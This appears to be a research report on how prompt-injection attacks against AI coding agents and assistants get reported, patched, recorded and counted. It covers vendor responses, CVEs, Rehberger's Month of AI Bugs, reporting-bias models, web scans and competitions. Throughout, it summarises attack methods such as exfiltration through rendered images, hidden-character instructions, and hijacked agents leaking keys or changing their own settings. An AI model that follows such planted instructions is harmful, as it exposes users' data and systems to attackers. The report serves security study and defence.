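Anthropic issued three patches over about three months, according to an attendee's notes on Meged's Black Hat talk, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*. When Meged reported that the agent could read files outside its working folder, Anthropic first replied that this was outside its threat model, but that it would be interested in an attack that used the weakness to steal data. He submitted one, and Anthropic closed the channel he had used. The agent could still read the files, and Meged used this again in the third round.

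Anthropic had a fair reason to ask for proof of harm, since reading a file on a temporary machine may achieve nothing. But once it had the proof, it repaired the last step of the attack and left the earlier one in place, which is a drawback of the impact test. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that the company eventually assigned the work CVE-2026-54316. A single identifier for the whole series gives little idea of how many times the repair had failed.

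Meged thinks Anthropic was right to pay and doesn't accuse it of bad faith. He objects that paying for each bypass implies "we consider this closed", so a vendor can treat each one as a separate, settled matter even though the underlying exposure remains.

But paying for bypasses also gives researchers a reason to test patches. Anthropic paid RyotaK $3,800, plus a $1,000 bonus for bypassing its fixes. Without such bonuses, Anthropic might have heard about only the original hole. A vendor could keep paying for bypasses and still consider redesigning a feature after the second bypass in the same place.

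### Google's change to Gemini CLI

After Meged attacked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, Google patched the flaw and published an advisory. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces that advisory, dated 24 April, which rates the flaw 10.0, the highest possible severity, and credits both Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security. The identifier comes from GitHub's advisory database. The advisory gives no report date, so the case can't go in the table.

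When Gemini CLI ran without a person present, it used to trust the contents of its working folder automatically, even if a stranger had supplied them. Google changed it to ignore the folder's settings until the project's owner marks the folder as trusted. Google also made it enforce the details of the owner's list of permitted commands in a mode where it had previously ignored them.

The first change is closer to a redesign than a bug fix. Google warned that it would break some existing automated workflows, which vendors usually try hard to avoid. The second is an ordinary bug fix, and it was overdue because owners who had written a strict list were not getting the protection they had asked for.

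Help Net Security quotes Meged as defining a structural fix as one that "re-validates trust at the point of consumption". This means the software should check whether an action is safe just before taking it, rather than relying on a label that another component attached earlier. Google's changes partly achieve this. A hijacked Gemini CLI can still follow a stranger's instructions, but it is less able to carry them out.

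Owners can also restore the old trust with a single setting. The advisory tells owners whose workflows process text from strangers to read Google's guidance on hardening those workflows first. Some will presumably change the setting to get a broken workflow running again without reading the guidance.

OpenAI split its vulnerable workflow into separate jobs so that an agent reading untrusted text could no longer leave instructions for a more powerful one. This changed the workflow's design, but only in OpenAI's own project. Underhill reports the researchers' warning that other organisations with similar workflows might still be vulnerable.

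A vendor's fix date can come well before users are safe. Microsoft patched SearchLeak on its own servers, so customers had to do nothing. But many projects had copied Anthropic's flawed example, and correcting the original does not correct the copies. Google's GitHub Action installs the latest version of Gemini CLI by default, but project owners who chose a specific version have to upgrade.

### Whether closing one channel helps

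Some researchers think it is a mistake to call a blocked prompt a fix. mbgsec's blog post *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* argues that blocking one prompt barely protects anyone, because someone will find another, often on the same day, and that calling the flaw fixed therefore gives customers false confidence. The post compares prompt injections to malware samples, which researchers share openly instead of reporting each one to Microsoft. It recommends that vendors and researchers reserve private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture.

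The argument is convincing about the wording of injected prompts but much weaker about the channels that attacks use. The malware comparison helps show why, since Microsoft does not treat each new virus as a flaw in Windows but does repair the holes that viruses use. SearchLeak depended on three weaknesses, two of them types that web developers have known about for years. Varonis says the attack needed all three, so repairing any one would have stopped it, whatever instructions the attacker wrote.

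The disagreement is also narrower than the post's title suggests, because the architecture usually includes an open channel. Google's fix to the browsing tool would probably count as a useful outcome of private disclosure even by the post's standard.

A better objection is that an agent may have many channels for getting data out. If an attacker already knows five and the vendor closes one, the attacker loses almost nothing. Vendors also add channels whenever they connect an agent to another service. ZombieAgent and Meged's later rounds both support this objection.

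Yet both attacks also became harder to carry out. An attacker who can take only one character at a time is more likely to steal a password than a whole mailbox, and most criminals are less patient than researchers. Closing a channel should therefore reduce harm even when a determined expert can find another. We don't know by how much, because none of these accounts measures how many attacks a fix prevented.

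The Cline case shows the danger of waiting for a perfect design and of assuming that public disclosure alone will protect people. Khan had good reason to publish, because private reports had gone unanswered for 40 days. According to RyotaK, an attacker exploited the misconfiguration in Cline's setup on 17 February, eight days after Khan's post, though the attacker may have found it independently. Even a narrow fix in January might have protected the developer machines that were compromised, which Intelligibberish numbers at 4,000.

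## How researchers' blogs became the main record

Outsiders know about ShadowLeak and the vulnerabilities in Anthropic's GitHub Action largely because Radware and RyotaK wrote about them. A working attack can also be recorded in a CVE, a vendor's bulletin or several other places, but each has its own criteria, and prompt injections often don't meet them.

### Places that record exploits

| Place | What gets in | Who decides | Detail that usually survives |
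|---|---|---|---|
| CVE entry | A flaw that an assigner accepts as a vulnerability | An authorised organisation, often the vendor | Product, versions, short description |
| GitHub advisory | A flaw in a project on GitHub | The project's maintainers | Affected and fixed versions, impact |
| Vendor bulletin | Whatever the vendor thinks customers should know | The vendor | Fix dates, the vendor's view of the risk |
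| Disclosed bounty report | A report that the vendor agrees to open | The vendor, usually with the researcher | Messages from both sides |
| Incident database | Published accounts that someone submits | The database's editors | Whatever the original contained |
| Security firm's advisory | Flaws that the firm's own staff found | The firm | Severity, technical summary, patch status |
| Researcher's blog | Anything | The researcher | Method, dates, one side's account of the replies |

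A GitHub advisory may be the most practical of these for a user who only wants to know whether to update. In *GHSA-wrh9-463x-7wvv*, mrubens (2025) describes a coding agent that could run an attacker's commands alongside one the user had approved in advance. mrubens identifies the version that fixes the flaw and explains that the attack works only if the user has changed a default setting. But the affected-package field reads "No package listed", so a tool that matches advisories to installed packages could miss the advisory.

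Open-source projects sometimes discuss flaws in a public issue tracker, which can hold more detail than a CVE entry. Eclipse Foundation's *Identified Vulnerabilities in Eclipse Theia AI Features* separates the ways to inject a prompt into Theia, its platform for building code editors, from the harm that can follow. It also records that one injection route worked on macOS but only intermittently on Windows, a result that has no obvious place in a CVE entry.

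Security firms can publish numbered advisories about other companies' products without the vendor's agreement. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes how instructions planted in the comment sections of blogs and news sites could be saved to ChatGPT's memory and leak what it had stored about the user. Tenable rated the flaw Medium and listed it as unpatched. It chose the rating and decided to publish on its own, although the advisory's format looks official.

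A bounty report would be the best record of a dispute, because it contains what each side wrote at the time, but vendors rarely have much reason to make one public. Even GitLab, which obtained a CVE for its prompt-injection flaw, restricted access to the underlying report.

### CVE rules for AI products and cloud services

The CVE Program's rules allow CVEs for prompt-injection flaws in hosted AI products, and SearchLeak has one even though Microsoft fixed Copilot on its own servers. But if a vendor has already fixed a hosted assistant and thinks the harm was modest, it can probably publish nothing without breaking the rules.

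When a vendor declines a report because it considers the behaviour intended, that same vendor often gets the first say over whether to assign a CVE. The researcher can challenge that decision, but this takes unpaid work, whereas they can publish a blog post without anyone's permission.

Vendors can also pay a bounty for a report without creating an official record of it. In April 2026, Aonan Guan and two colleagues at Johns Hopkins University published "Comment and Control", an attack delivered through the title of a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). According to OODA Loop, the attack made Anthropic's code-review agent post its own access key as a public comment, and also worked on Google's and GitHub's agents. VibeCodeHQ reports that all three vendors paid Guan bounties but none assigned a CVE or published an advisory.

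VibeCodeHQ is a minor source, and a statement from the vendors would be better evidence. If VibeCodeHQ is right, though, anyone who searched only official records would find no trace of the attack. Yet at least one vendor took the report seriously. A press account reposted by ThreatCluster says that after Anthropic received the first version in October, it asked Guan whether he could steal more sensitive data, and he showed that he could.

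It is also unclear who is responsible for fixing some weaknesses. Several models follow instructions written in characters that are invisible on screen. Rehberger reported this to Google in February 2024, and Google accepted it as a valid bug. Eighteen months later, according to Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, Google's coding agent Jules still followed hidden instructions because the Gemini models it runs on did.

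Rehberger believes OpenAI is the only major vendor to have addressed the problem in its models. Companies that build on other vendors' models have to filter out the characters themselves, as Sourcegraph did for its coding agent Amp. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* calls that fix simple and effective. The same weakness could therefore lead to one CVE for a model or a separate CVE for each product built on it. Rehberger's August 2025 posts on hidden text in Jules, Amp, Windsurf and Amazon's coding assistant report no CVEs.

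### The Month of AI Bugs

Those posts are part of the largest single addition to the exploit record, a series that Rehberger published in August 2025 at a rate of about one post a day. Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) says the project aims to raise awareness of security flaws in AI agents, especially coding agents, and to draw attention to unresponsive vendors to "encourage accountability and timely action". It also argues that vendors should triage and fix flaws faster. A series with these aims is likely to include more unresponsive vendors than a random sample of reports would.

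Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts covering 15 named products, from ChatGPT and Claude Code to smaller agents such as Manus and Cline. One post deals with research agents in general, and the last demonstrates an AI virus. The table gives the outcomes in 20 of the posts.

| Product (vendor) | Posts | Outcome when Rehberger published |
|---|---|---|
| Amp (Sourcegraph) | 3 | Fixed |
| Amazon Q Developer (AWS) | 3 | Fixed |
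| Kiro (AWS) | 1 | Fixed |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 1 | Refused |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 1 | No news of a fix |
| Devin (Cognition) | 3 | No news of a fix |
| OpenHands (All-Hands AI) | 2 | No news of a fix |
| Windsurf (Windsurf) | 3 | No news of a fix until the series began |
| Jules (Google) | 3 | No news of a fix in two posts, no outcome given in one |

Seven posts report a fix and one reports a refusal. When he prepared 11 others, Rehberger had heard nothing about a fix, usually despite asking more than once. The remaining post, Embrace The Red's *Jules Zombie Agent*, says only that he shared the information with Google in May.

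None of these 20 posts reports a CVE. Two of the other nine have a CVE in the title, one on Claude Code and one on GitHub Copilot, and both vendors fixed those flaws. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) lists a third CVE, for the code editor Cursor. Across the whole series, at least nine posts describe a fixed flaw and at least three describe a flaw with a CVE.

Counting posts overstates the evidence about vendors. All seven fixes in the table came from two companies. Rehberger reported the flaws described in the three Devin posts to Cognition on the same day, so Cognition's silence is counted three times. Of the nine products, vendors had fixed three, refused to fix one and given no news about five.

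The refusal concerned a list of 71 internet domains that Codex, OpenAI's cloud coding agent, could contact if the user chose a setting for common dependencies. Anyone could rent a server under one of those domains, and Rehberger used this to take remote control of the machine Codex was working on. He reported it on 10 June, and OpenAI closed the report as "Not Applicable" the same day, according to Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*. Internet access was off by default and OpenAI warned users about the risks, which may explain the closure. OpenAI was also asking users for feedback on the list in its documentation.

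Willison noticed that many vendors had not fixed their flaws within 90 or 120 days. He suggested that most of the remaining flaws could not be fixed without badly damaging the product's usefulness. That is plausible for Devin, whose customers want it to browse and run commands without supervision. Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action* describes a built-in Devin tool that could expose the files on its machine to the public internet. Cognition presumably included the tool because developers like to show each other unfinished websites.

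That explanation fits the other unfixed flaws less well. Several of the agents could leak data by displaying an image from an attacker's server. Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code* reports that Sourcegraph quickly fixed this flaw. Devin, OpenHands, Windsurf and Jules had the same flaw, and few developers would miss the ability to load images from unknown servers. Rehberger thought the flaw in Jules would be quite easy to fix (Embrace The Red's *Google Jules*).

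Publication got some vendors to answer. Windsurf had acknowledged Rehberger's reports in late spring and then ignored his questions. Once the series was under way, it contacted him and promised fixes, according to an update in Embrace The Red's *Windsurf*. All-Hands AI replied the day the first OpenHands post appeared, although Rehberger notes that an email he had sent the day before might have prompted the reply.

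Five days after that post, OpenHands published *Mitigating Prompt Injection Attacks in Software Agents*, in which Brennan (2025) warned that an agent becomes vulnerable once it can read untrusted data and can also either take destructive actions or send data out. Rehberger had told the company nearly the same thing in March.

### Amazon's account and Rehberger's

The Amazon posts are especially useful because AWS, Amazon's cloud division, later published its own account of the same flaws. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* describes how Amazon's coding assistant could leak a developer's secrets by running a command without the developer's approval. A second post describes how another command that ran without approval let an attacker run any program on the developer's computer. Rehberger compares the first flaw to the one in Claude Code and the second to the one in GitHub Copilot, both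 of which have CVEs.

AWS fixed the second flaw within two weeks. It then asked Rehberger to delay publication so it could arrange a CVE, and he waited four weeks. The day before his post appeared, AWS told him it would not assign one because the attack "first requires system compromise". He wrote that he did not understand what this meant.

AWS's reason is hard to reconcile with the demonstration, in which the developer only had to open a file from someone else's project and ask the assistant to explain it. AWS may have counted the malicious file's presence as a compromise, but developers download strangers' code every day, and many use a coding assistant to find out what it does. The assistant was also an extension installed on developers' own machines, so they needed the new version to be safe. Vendors usually say nothing about flaws in hosted products because users don't have to install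 a fix, but that reason did not apply.

On 7 October 2025, about seven weeks after the Month of AI Bugs posts, AWS published an official bulletin, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), apparently in response to them. The bulletin opens by saying that AWS is aware of the posts, and it lists no CVE. It thanks Embrace The Red by name, which partly answers Rehberger's complaint that AWS seemed reluctant to credit researchers or tell customers about flaws in such products.

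Rehberger couldn't tell which version had fixed the leak of secrets, but the AWS bulletin gives both the version and the date, 29 July. The bulletin also adds an important qualification about Kiro, AWS's code editor, which an attacker could hijack to change its own settings. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* reports that version 0.1.42 fixed the flaw. According to AWS, that version asks for approval only in Supervised mode, although the flaw also affected Autopilot mode. Someone who had read only the blog might have updated Kiro, left it in Autopilot mode and assumed it was safe.

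AWS also made mistakes. Its list of affected versions includes Kiro 0.1.42, the version that contains the fix, probably because someone left out a "less than" sign. It says the Kiro attack "requires local system access", whereas Rehberger describes a remote attacker who controls anything Kiro reads. His description fits his demonstration better, though AWS is the better source on the fixes.

In 2026 Amazon patched two more flaws in Amazon Q. Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* describes the first, which could expose a developer's cloud credentials if they just opened a stranger's project folder. The Next Web's *A single config file in a cloned repository* reports that the second, which has a CVE, let an attacker write files anywhere on the developer's system. Neither attack, as described, depends on persuading a model to do anything. That may make such flaws easier for a vendor to recognise as vulnerabilities,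 or AWS may have become more willing to assign CVEs since 2025.

### How posts are copied into other records

OffSeq, which runs a feed of security threats, soon reproduced the text of AWS's bulletin, including the reference to the blog posts. A security team that receives OffSeq's alert is therefore reading AWS's description of flaws that Rehberger reported. Rehberger's blog, the bulletin and the feed contain only two accounts of the Amazon Q flaws between them. AWS also thanked HiddenLayer and a researcher called MaccariTA, so other people may have found some of the flaws too.

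The AI Incident Database holds a complete copy of the post about Antigravity's privileged messages, which first appeared on the blog deadbits.ai. The copy includes the attack, the author's timeline and his paraphrase of Google's reply. It will remain available if the blog disappears, and it has a stable number, 6703, that others can cite. But copying a post doesn't verify it, and the entry adds no statement from Google.

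Copying a post can also make a demonstration look like a real incident. The Antigravity author tested his attack on himself, and it only wrote a harmless message to a file, yet a database of incidents now includes his account. AI Era's *Jules AI Kill Chain*, an entry in an anonymous catalogue, describes an attack on Jules much like the one Rehberger demonstrated. Rehberger's was a proof of concept with no victim, but the entry presents its attack as a case in which "a frontier-vendor agent failed" and describes what the user saw. Anyone who counts incidents from such catalogues could count demonstrations as crimes.

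Willison's weblog may be the most useful informal index. By August 2026 it had 45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks", many of them short introductions to other people's research (Willison). He reads the original work and sometimes disputes it or accepts a correction, so his index gets a little of the checking that a database of copies lacks. However, he alone selects the entries, based on what interests him.

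### Reasons to publish and reasons to wait

A bounty gives researchers a reason to delay publishing. Google requires those who want a reward to give it time to fix the flaw before they disclose it. Otherwise, Google says it does not try to control which flaws researchers disclose or how, telling them that "we buy bugs, not silence." It also comments on their drafts.

Once Google has closed a report as ineligible, its author has no reward to lose by publishing and no fix to wait for. The Antigravity author published five days after Google's reply, citing that decision as his reason. Rehberger, by contrast, held his Codex post for more than seven weeks after OpenAI closed his report, apparently to include it in his series.

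When a vendor doesn't respond, researchers publish after a deadline, often 90 days. Rehberger waited longer than that with several vendors. He planned to present the OpenHands leak in a conference keynote in March 2025 but removed it because there was no fix (Embrace The Red's *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta*). He published nearly five months after his report, when there was still no fix. He followed the same timetable for the second OpenHands flaw, which let an attacker take control of the agent's machine.

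AWS had no public bounty, and its reporting channel on HackerOne did not at first cover its AI products, so Rehberger would not have lost a payment by publishing early. He still waited, in return for a CVE that he never received. He may be less willing to wait the next time a vendor asks.

Other findings reach the public only in part. Anthropic's old disclosure policy asked researchers to stay silent until the company gave written notice, and private bounty programmes may set stricter terms. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) describes working attacks that bypassed human approval of commands on three agent platforms. Trail of Bits wrote that it could not name the products. Developers can still learn from the design mistakes, but customers can't find out whether they are using one of the three products.

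Security firms also have a commercial reason to publish, because research attracts customers. 0DIN published an attack on Cursor and made the useful observation that repeated requests for approval push users into allowing very broad commands. It also listed its own scanner among the takeaways as a way to block such attacks. The prospect of customers gives the firm a reason to choose a product they have heard of and to describe the danger in strong terms, though that doesn't make the finding wrong.

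Rehberger has less to sell, although he asks readers to subscribe to his videos, and attention presumably helps his career. He paid $500 for a month's access to Devin, an expense a firm could absorb more easily. Cognition acknowledged his report, then stopped answering his questions (Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*).

### Strengths and gaps

Blogs preserve details that official records tend to leave out. Without Rehberger's posts, nobody outside OpenAI would know that it closed the Codex report within a day, and AWS's bulletin does not mention that the company had considered a CVE. CVE entries and advisories describe flaws that somebody has accepted, but blog posts can also describe flaws that a vendor declined or ignored, often with dates.

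But these accounts give only the researchers' side. Rehberger gives the status of the Codex report but not OpenAI's reasoning, if it offered any. He also says OpenAI gave him no update on a ChatGPT flaw he first reported in October 2024, though he notes that the company had recently changed the feature involved (Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*). OpenAI may have been working on a fix without telling him.

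A blog has no editor, and small errors get through. Rehberger writes in one post that Jules originally approved its own plans after 30 seconds, and gives the figure as 20 seconds in the next day's post. Amazon Q's "1 million downloads" become "1 million users" within a single post, although one person can download a program several times. These errors don't affect the attacks, but errors about a vendor's replies would matter more, and readers have no way to detect them.

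Readers have the most trouble checking flaws that vendors have not fixed. Rehberger withheld the text of his attacks on ChatGPT and Windsurf to avoid helping criminals, so outsiders could not repeat them (Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf* marks the gaps as redacted). He promised to publish the details after a fix, but by then the attacks should no longer work, and nobody outside the company can test an old version of a hosted product like ChatGPT. Videos and confirmation from the vendor help readers judge such claims. Sourcegraph's quick repairs are good evidence that the Amp flaws were real, including the one that let a hijacked agent rewrite its own settings (Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*).

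These blogs also have few authors, who tend to test the same kinds of product. Most of the 15 products in the Month of AI Bugs are tools for software developers. In December 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported on IDEsaster, another large collection by researchers, which covered some 30 flaws in coding tools. Such tools are dangerous because they run commands, but they are also cheap and familiar to the people who do this research. Outside researchers can't simply sign up for an agent that a bank has built for its own staff.

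Even for a heavily tested product, no single source has the whole record. Rehberger's posts on Windsurf report that it can leak secrets, store lasting false memories and follow instructions in hidden text, but none of them mentions a CVE. Other sources describe at least two CVEs for prompt injection in Windsurf. Adversa AI's *Windsurf Agent Security Risks* lists one from 2025, in which the attack enters through a file's name. CypherByte's *CVE-2026-30615* describes one from 2026, which lets an attacker run code on the user's machine. To find all of these flaws, a reader would need both the CVE entries and Rehberger's posts.

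## How triage changes which attacks are on record

When a vendor rejects a report, the researcher may publish the attack at once or drop the matter, which keeps the attack out of the exploit record. So rejection can make a kind of attack look more common or rarer than it is, depending on how researchers respond.

### A model of the reporting filter

A simple model separates these effects. It covers attacks that become public only after a private report, and it needs four numbers for each kind of attack:

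- r, the chance that someone reports a working attack to the vendor
- a, the chance that the vendor accepts the report
- u, the chance that an account of the attack appears after acceptance
- v, the chance that an account appears after rejection

The chance that a working attack enters the record is then:

r × [a × u + (1 − a) × v]

The two terms in the brackets represent publication after a vendor accepts a report and publication after it rejects one. The table applies the formula to 100 attacks that steal data and 100 that only manipulate a model's output. All the numbers are invented.

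| Case | Kind of attack | r | a | u | v | Records per 100 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Data theft | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | About 32 |
| One | Output manipulation | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | About 6 |
| Two | Data theft | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | About 15 |
| Two | Output manipulation | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | About 26 |

In case one, researchers report 60 of the 100 data thefts. The vendor accepts 48 and rejects 12, and 24 of the accepted attacks and about eight of the rejected ones enter the public record. Researchers report only 20 of the 100 output manipulations, and about six of those enter the record. A reader would find about five thefts for every output manipulation, although both are equally common.

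In case two, researchers report both kinds of attack equally often and usually publish when the vendor rejects a report. The acceptance rates are the same as before, but output manipulation outnumbers theft by 26 to 15. So rejection can either hide a kind of attack or over-represent it in the public record.

A higher acceptance rate adds records only if u is larger than v. In case one, u is smaller than v for data theft, so if the vendor had accepted only 10% of theft reports, the record would contain 41 thefts instead of 32. Output manipulation has few records in case one mainly because researchers seldom report it. If they reported it as often as data theft, there would be 19 records of it instead of six. A vendor's written rules could be discouraging researchers from submitting these reports.

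The record can also make vendors look stricter than they are. In case two, vendors reject 55% of the reports they receive, but 74% of the recorded attacks come from rejected reports.

In principle, an analyst could correct the record by dividing the count of each kind of attack by the chance that such an attack enters the record, but only if the analyst knows those chances. Applying case two's chances to case one's records would give an estimate of about 213 thefts and 24 output manipulations. That ratio, nearly nine to one, is further from the truth than the uncorrected ratio.

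The model leaves out attacks that researchers publish without reporting them, as PromptArmor did with Antigravity. Including them would require adding a term, (1 − r) × d, where d is the chance that a researcher publishes an unreported attack. The model also keeps the four chances fixed, but a researcher who has had a bad experience with a vendor may stop reporting to it.

### Which attacks the record favours

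People who maintain vulnerability databases have complained about similar problems for years. *Buying Into the Bias* (Christey and Martin, 2013) describes four kinds of bias in vulnerability statistics. Selection bias comes from what researchers choose to test and which sources a database monitors. Publication bias comes from how much of their work researchers publish. Measurement bias covers mistakes in verifying and rating flaws. Abstraction bias, a term Christey and Martin coined, covers differences in counting, such as when one database gives ten flaws a single identifier and another gives each flaw its own.

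All four biases affect accounts of prompt injection. Nobody has measured their size, so we can only judge which way each one probably skews the record.

The first likely distortion is that the record contains too many attacks that steal data or take actions, and too few that only mislead the user. Vendors' impact tests favour attacks that steal data or take actions, and researchers seem to favour them too when choosing which rejected reports to publish. The disputed closures at Slack, Anthropic, Perplexity and OpenAI all concerned stolen data or control of a machine. Piao and colleagues compared vendors' policies with academic research and with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Most of the incidents concerned content safety, while vendors and academics concentrated on technical flaws. This comparison is weak support, because the database includes harms such as discrimination that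 need no attacker. Confidence in this distortion should be moderate, since case two shows how rejection could have the opposite effect.

The record probably also favours attacks that work often, because OpenAI's 50% condition and other vendors' reproducibility tests screen out less reliable ones. Published accounts can make an attack look more reliable than it is. Suppose a researcher tries 50 wordings once each, and each has a 5% chance of working. The chance that at least one succeeds is 92%, and the researcher may report it as a working attack even though it will fail 19 times out of 20 when others try it.

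Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, found a milder form of this problem. When they reran a public competition's successful attacks on the same models, some failed, although at least half of those on the Claude and GPT models worked again. Confidence that triage distorts the record is high for programmes with a fixed threshold and moderate for the record as a whole, because bloggers can publish an attack that worked only once.

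There is stronger evidence that the record favours certain products. Coding tools dominate both the Month of AI Bugs and IDEsaster. Piao and colleagues found that vendors with clear rules on AI flaws are typically model providers, while those that refuse AI reports or have no reporting channel are often data-science companies, so someone who finds a flaw in a data-science product may have nowhere to report it. The record very likely over-represents coding tools and well-known assistants, but this does not mean they are less secure than other products. Christey and Martin describe two researchers who greatly increased the number of known flaws in a single product by concentrating on it.

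A few authors also have a large influence on the record. According to Christey and Martin, one researcher with a simple method caused a spike in reports of a particular file-handling flaw in August 2008, and the spike stood out in ten years of data. Rehberger's 29 posts in a month could do the same to a count of prompt injections. Reports can also fall when a prolific author stops publishing. Christey and Martin mention a prominent researcher of flaws in industrial control systems who began keeping his findings private to give his new business an advantage. A few researchers and security firms almost certainly wrote much of the record. The attacks they miss are harder to identify because they test different things.

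Publication schedules also affect the dates in the record. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four research teams that published attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. One team, from Manifold Security, showed that another browser extension could make Claude for Chrome read a user's email. The attack faked the user's clicks and needed no planted instructions, so it belongs in a loose count of agent attacks but not in a strict count of prompt injections.

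A burst of publications is therefore weak evidence of when attacks became possible or more common. The most recent attacks are also likely to be missing from the record, as CoSnitch was for about eight months. Confidence is high that publication dates cluster and that recent months look emptier than they were, but low in any trend drawn from the counts.

It is much less clear whether the record as a whole favours fixed or unfixed flaws. CVEs and advisories clearly lean towards fixed ones, but only seven of the 20 Month of AI Bugs posts with tabulated outcomes reported a fix. Some unfixed flaws are also missing because researchers are still keeping them confidential. In the model, which way the record leans depends largely on the difference between u and v.

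These judgements also depend on what counts as one attack. TechRadar lists four ways to exploit ZombieAgent, including one that stores lasting instructions in ChatGPT's memory and one that spreads to other people. Radware gave all four a single name, but another company could have published them as four findings.

### Injections on the live web

Scans of the web offer a partial check on the record because they can find instructions that attackers planted on websites and nobody reported to a vendor. The largest published scan is reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), by Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang with Giancarlo Pellegrino. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

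Researchers searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discussed such attacks. In Common Crawl they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000. They found another 3,312 through Censys and Shodan, two services that catalogue internet-connected servers. Those cases are useful for studying what injections look like, but not for estimating how common they are.

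Khodayari and colleagues sorted the combined set by purpose. Some injections had more than one, so the counts add up to more than 15,387.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade an AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
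| Exfiltrate data | 13 | 10 |

The 13 exfiltration attempts make up less than 0.1% of the total, and nine of them sought only a system prompt. Attempts to promote something were more than 100 times as common, but data theft appears throughout the published research on prompt injection. Most of the web injections targeted programs that collect web pages, while the exfiltration attempts mainly targeted customer-support agents, which appear much less often in the exploit record than coding tools do.

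These differences fit the suspected distortions of consequence and product, but don't prove them. The scan counted attempts, whereas the exploit record is supposed to contain attacks that work. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections on 13 models, presenting each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (about 1.6%). The rate reached 8% for small models reading plain text, which removes clues that an instruction was hidden on the page. In six cases, a model recognised the instruction as malicious but still followed it. The models only had to summarise pages and had no tools, so the test doesn't show what a capable agent would have done.

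The scan also misses many of the places where researchers plant instructions. Common Crawl doesn't contain email, calendars or private documents, and a site can show an injection only to AI agents while sending ordinary visitors a harmless page. The phrase search could miss subtle instructions, instructions in other languages and text inside images. Khodayari and colleagues therefore describe their figures as a lower bound. The scan bypassed vendors' triagers, but what it could find still depended partly on what researchers had already published, because the list of phrases came from academic papers, industry reports and public demonstrations.

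The count here also depends heavily on the unit. The 15,387 injections came from just 363 templates, and 54 of those accounted for 95% of the total. One template appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Of the affected Common Crawl pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then, so a count of injections on the web is not a count of new attacks.

Defensive injections are also hard to separate from harmful ones. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts requesting local data as part of its anti-abuse measures. The company says it will stop. A scan that sorted injections by stated purpose might classify these as protective, but the agents' owners would probably disagree.

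In April 2026, Google published the results of a scan of several Common Crawl editions. Google searched for known prompt-injection phrases, used Gemini to judge the intent of the matches, and had people check the results. It found a few attempts to steal data, but no significant use of the exfiltration techniques that security researchers had published in 2025. Criminals may not have adopted those techniques yet, or they may have been using them in emails, which the scan didn't cover.

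Google also found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Repeating one method on successive copies of the web detects trends better than counting blog posts does. But Google gave no totals, so the increase could be from only 25 cases to 33.

Two security companies looked for dangerous examples of prompt injection without trying to estimate how common they are. Forcepoint found ten injections whose aims included fraud, destroying data and stealing access keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) says that neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several websites and suspected organised tools. The ten cases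 show that such attacks exist but are weak evidence of how often each kind occurs, because Forcepoint was looking for threats and may have reported the most alarming ones.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a scam advertisement that contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. The group knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a working review system. Because defenders have limited information about which techniques succeed, Unit 42 rates attacks by what the attacker intended. It therefore rates an attempt to extract a system prompt as critical, although Microsoft places such attacks out of scope. Rating by intent can give a clumsy prank a high severity, but vendors' ratings can understate attacks whose harm is hard to demonstrate.

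### Public attack competitions

Competitions avoid several of the problems with web scans because the organisers record failed attempts and can check whether each attack worked. Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition in which 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models over about three weeks, for $40,000 in prizes. They worked through 41 scenarios, such as making an email assistant hide an urgent message. The results exclude four scenarios from an initial round. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final reply to the user.

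Every model was vulnerable. The participants succeeded 8,648 times, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 4.8% for agents using general tools, 3.1% for agents operating a computer screen and 2.5% for coding agents. Coding tools are prominent in the exploit record despite this low rate, which fits the view that researchers' choice of products accounts for much of that prominence. But the comparison is weak because the coding scenarios were different tasks, based on transcripts of real coding sessions.

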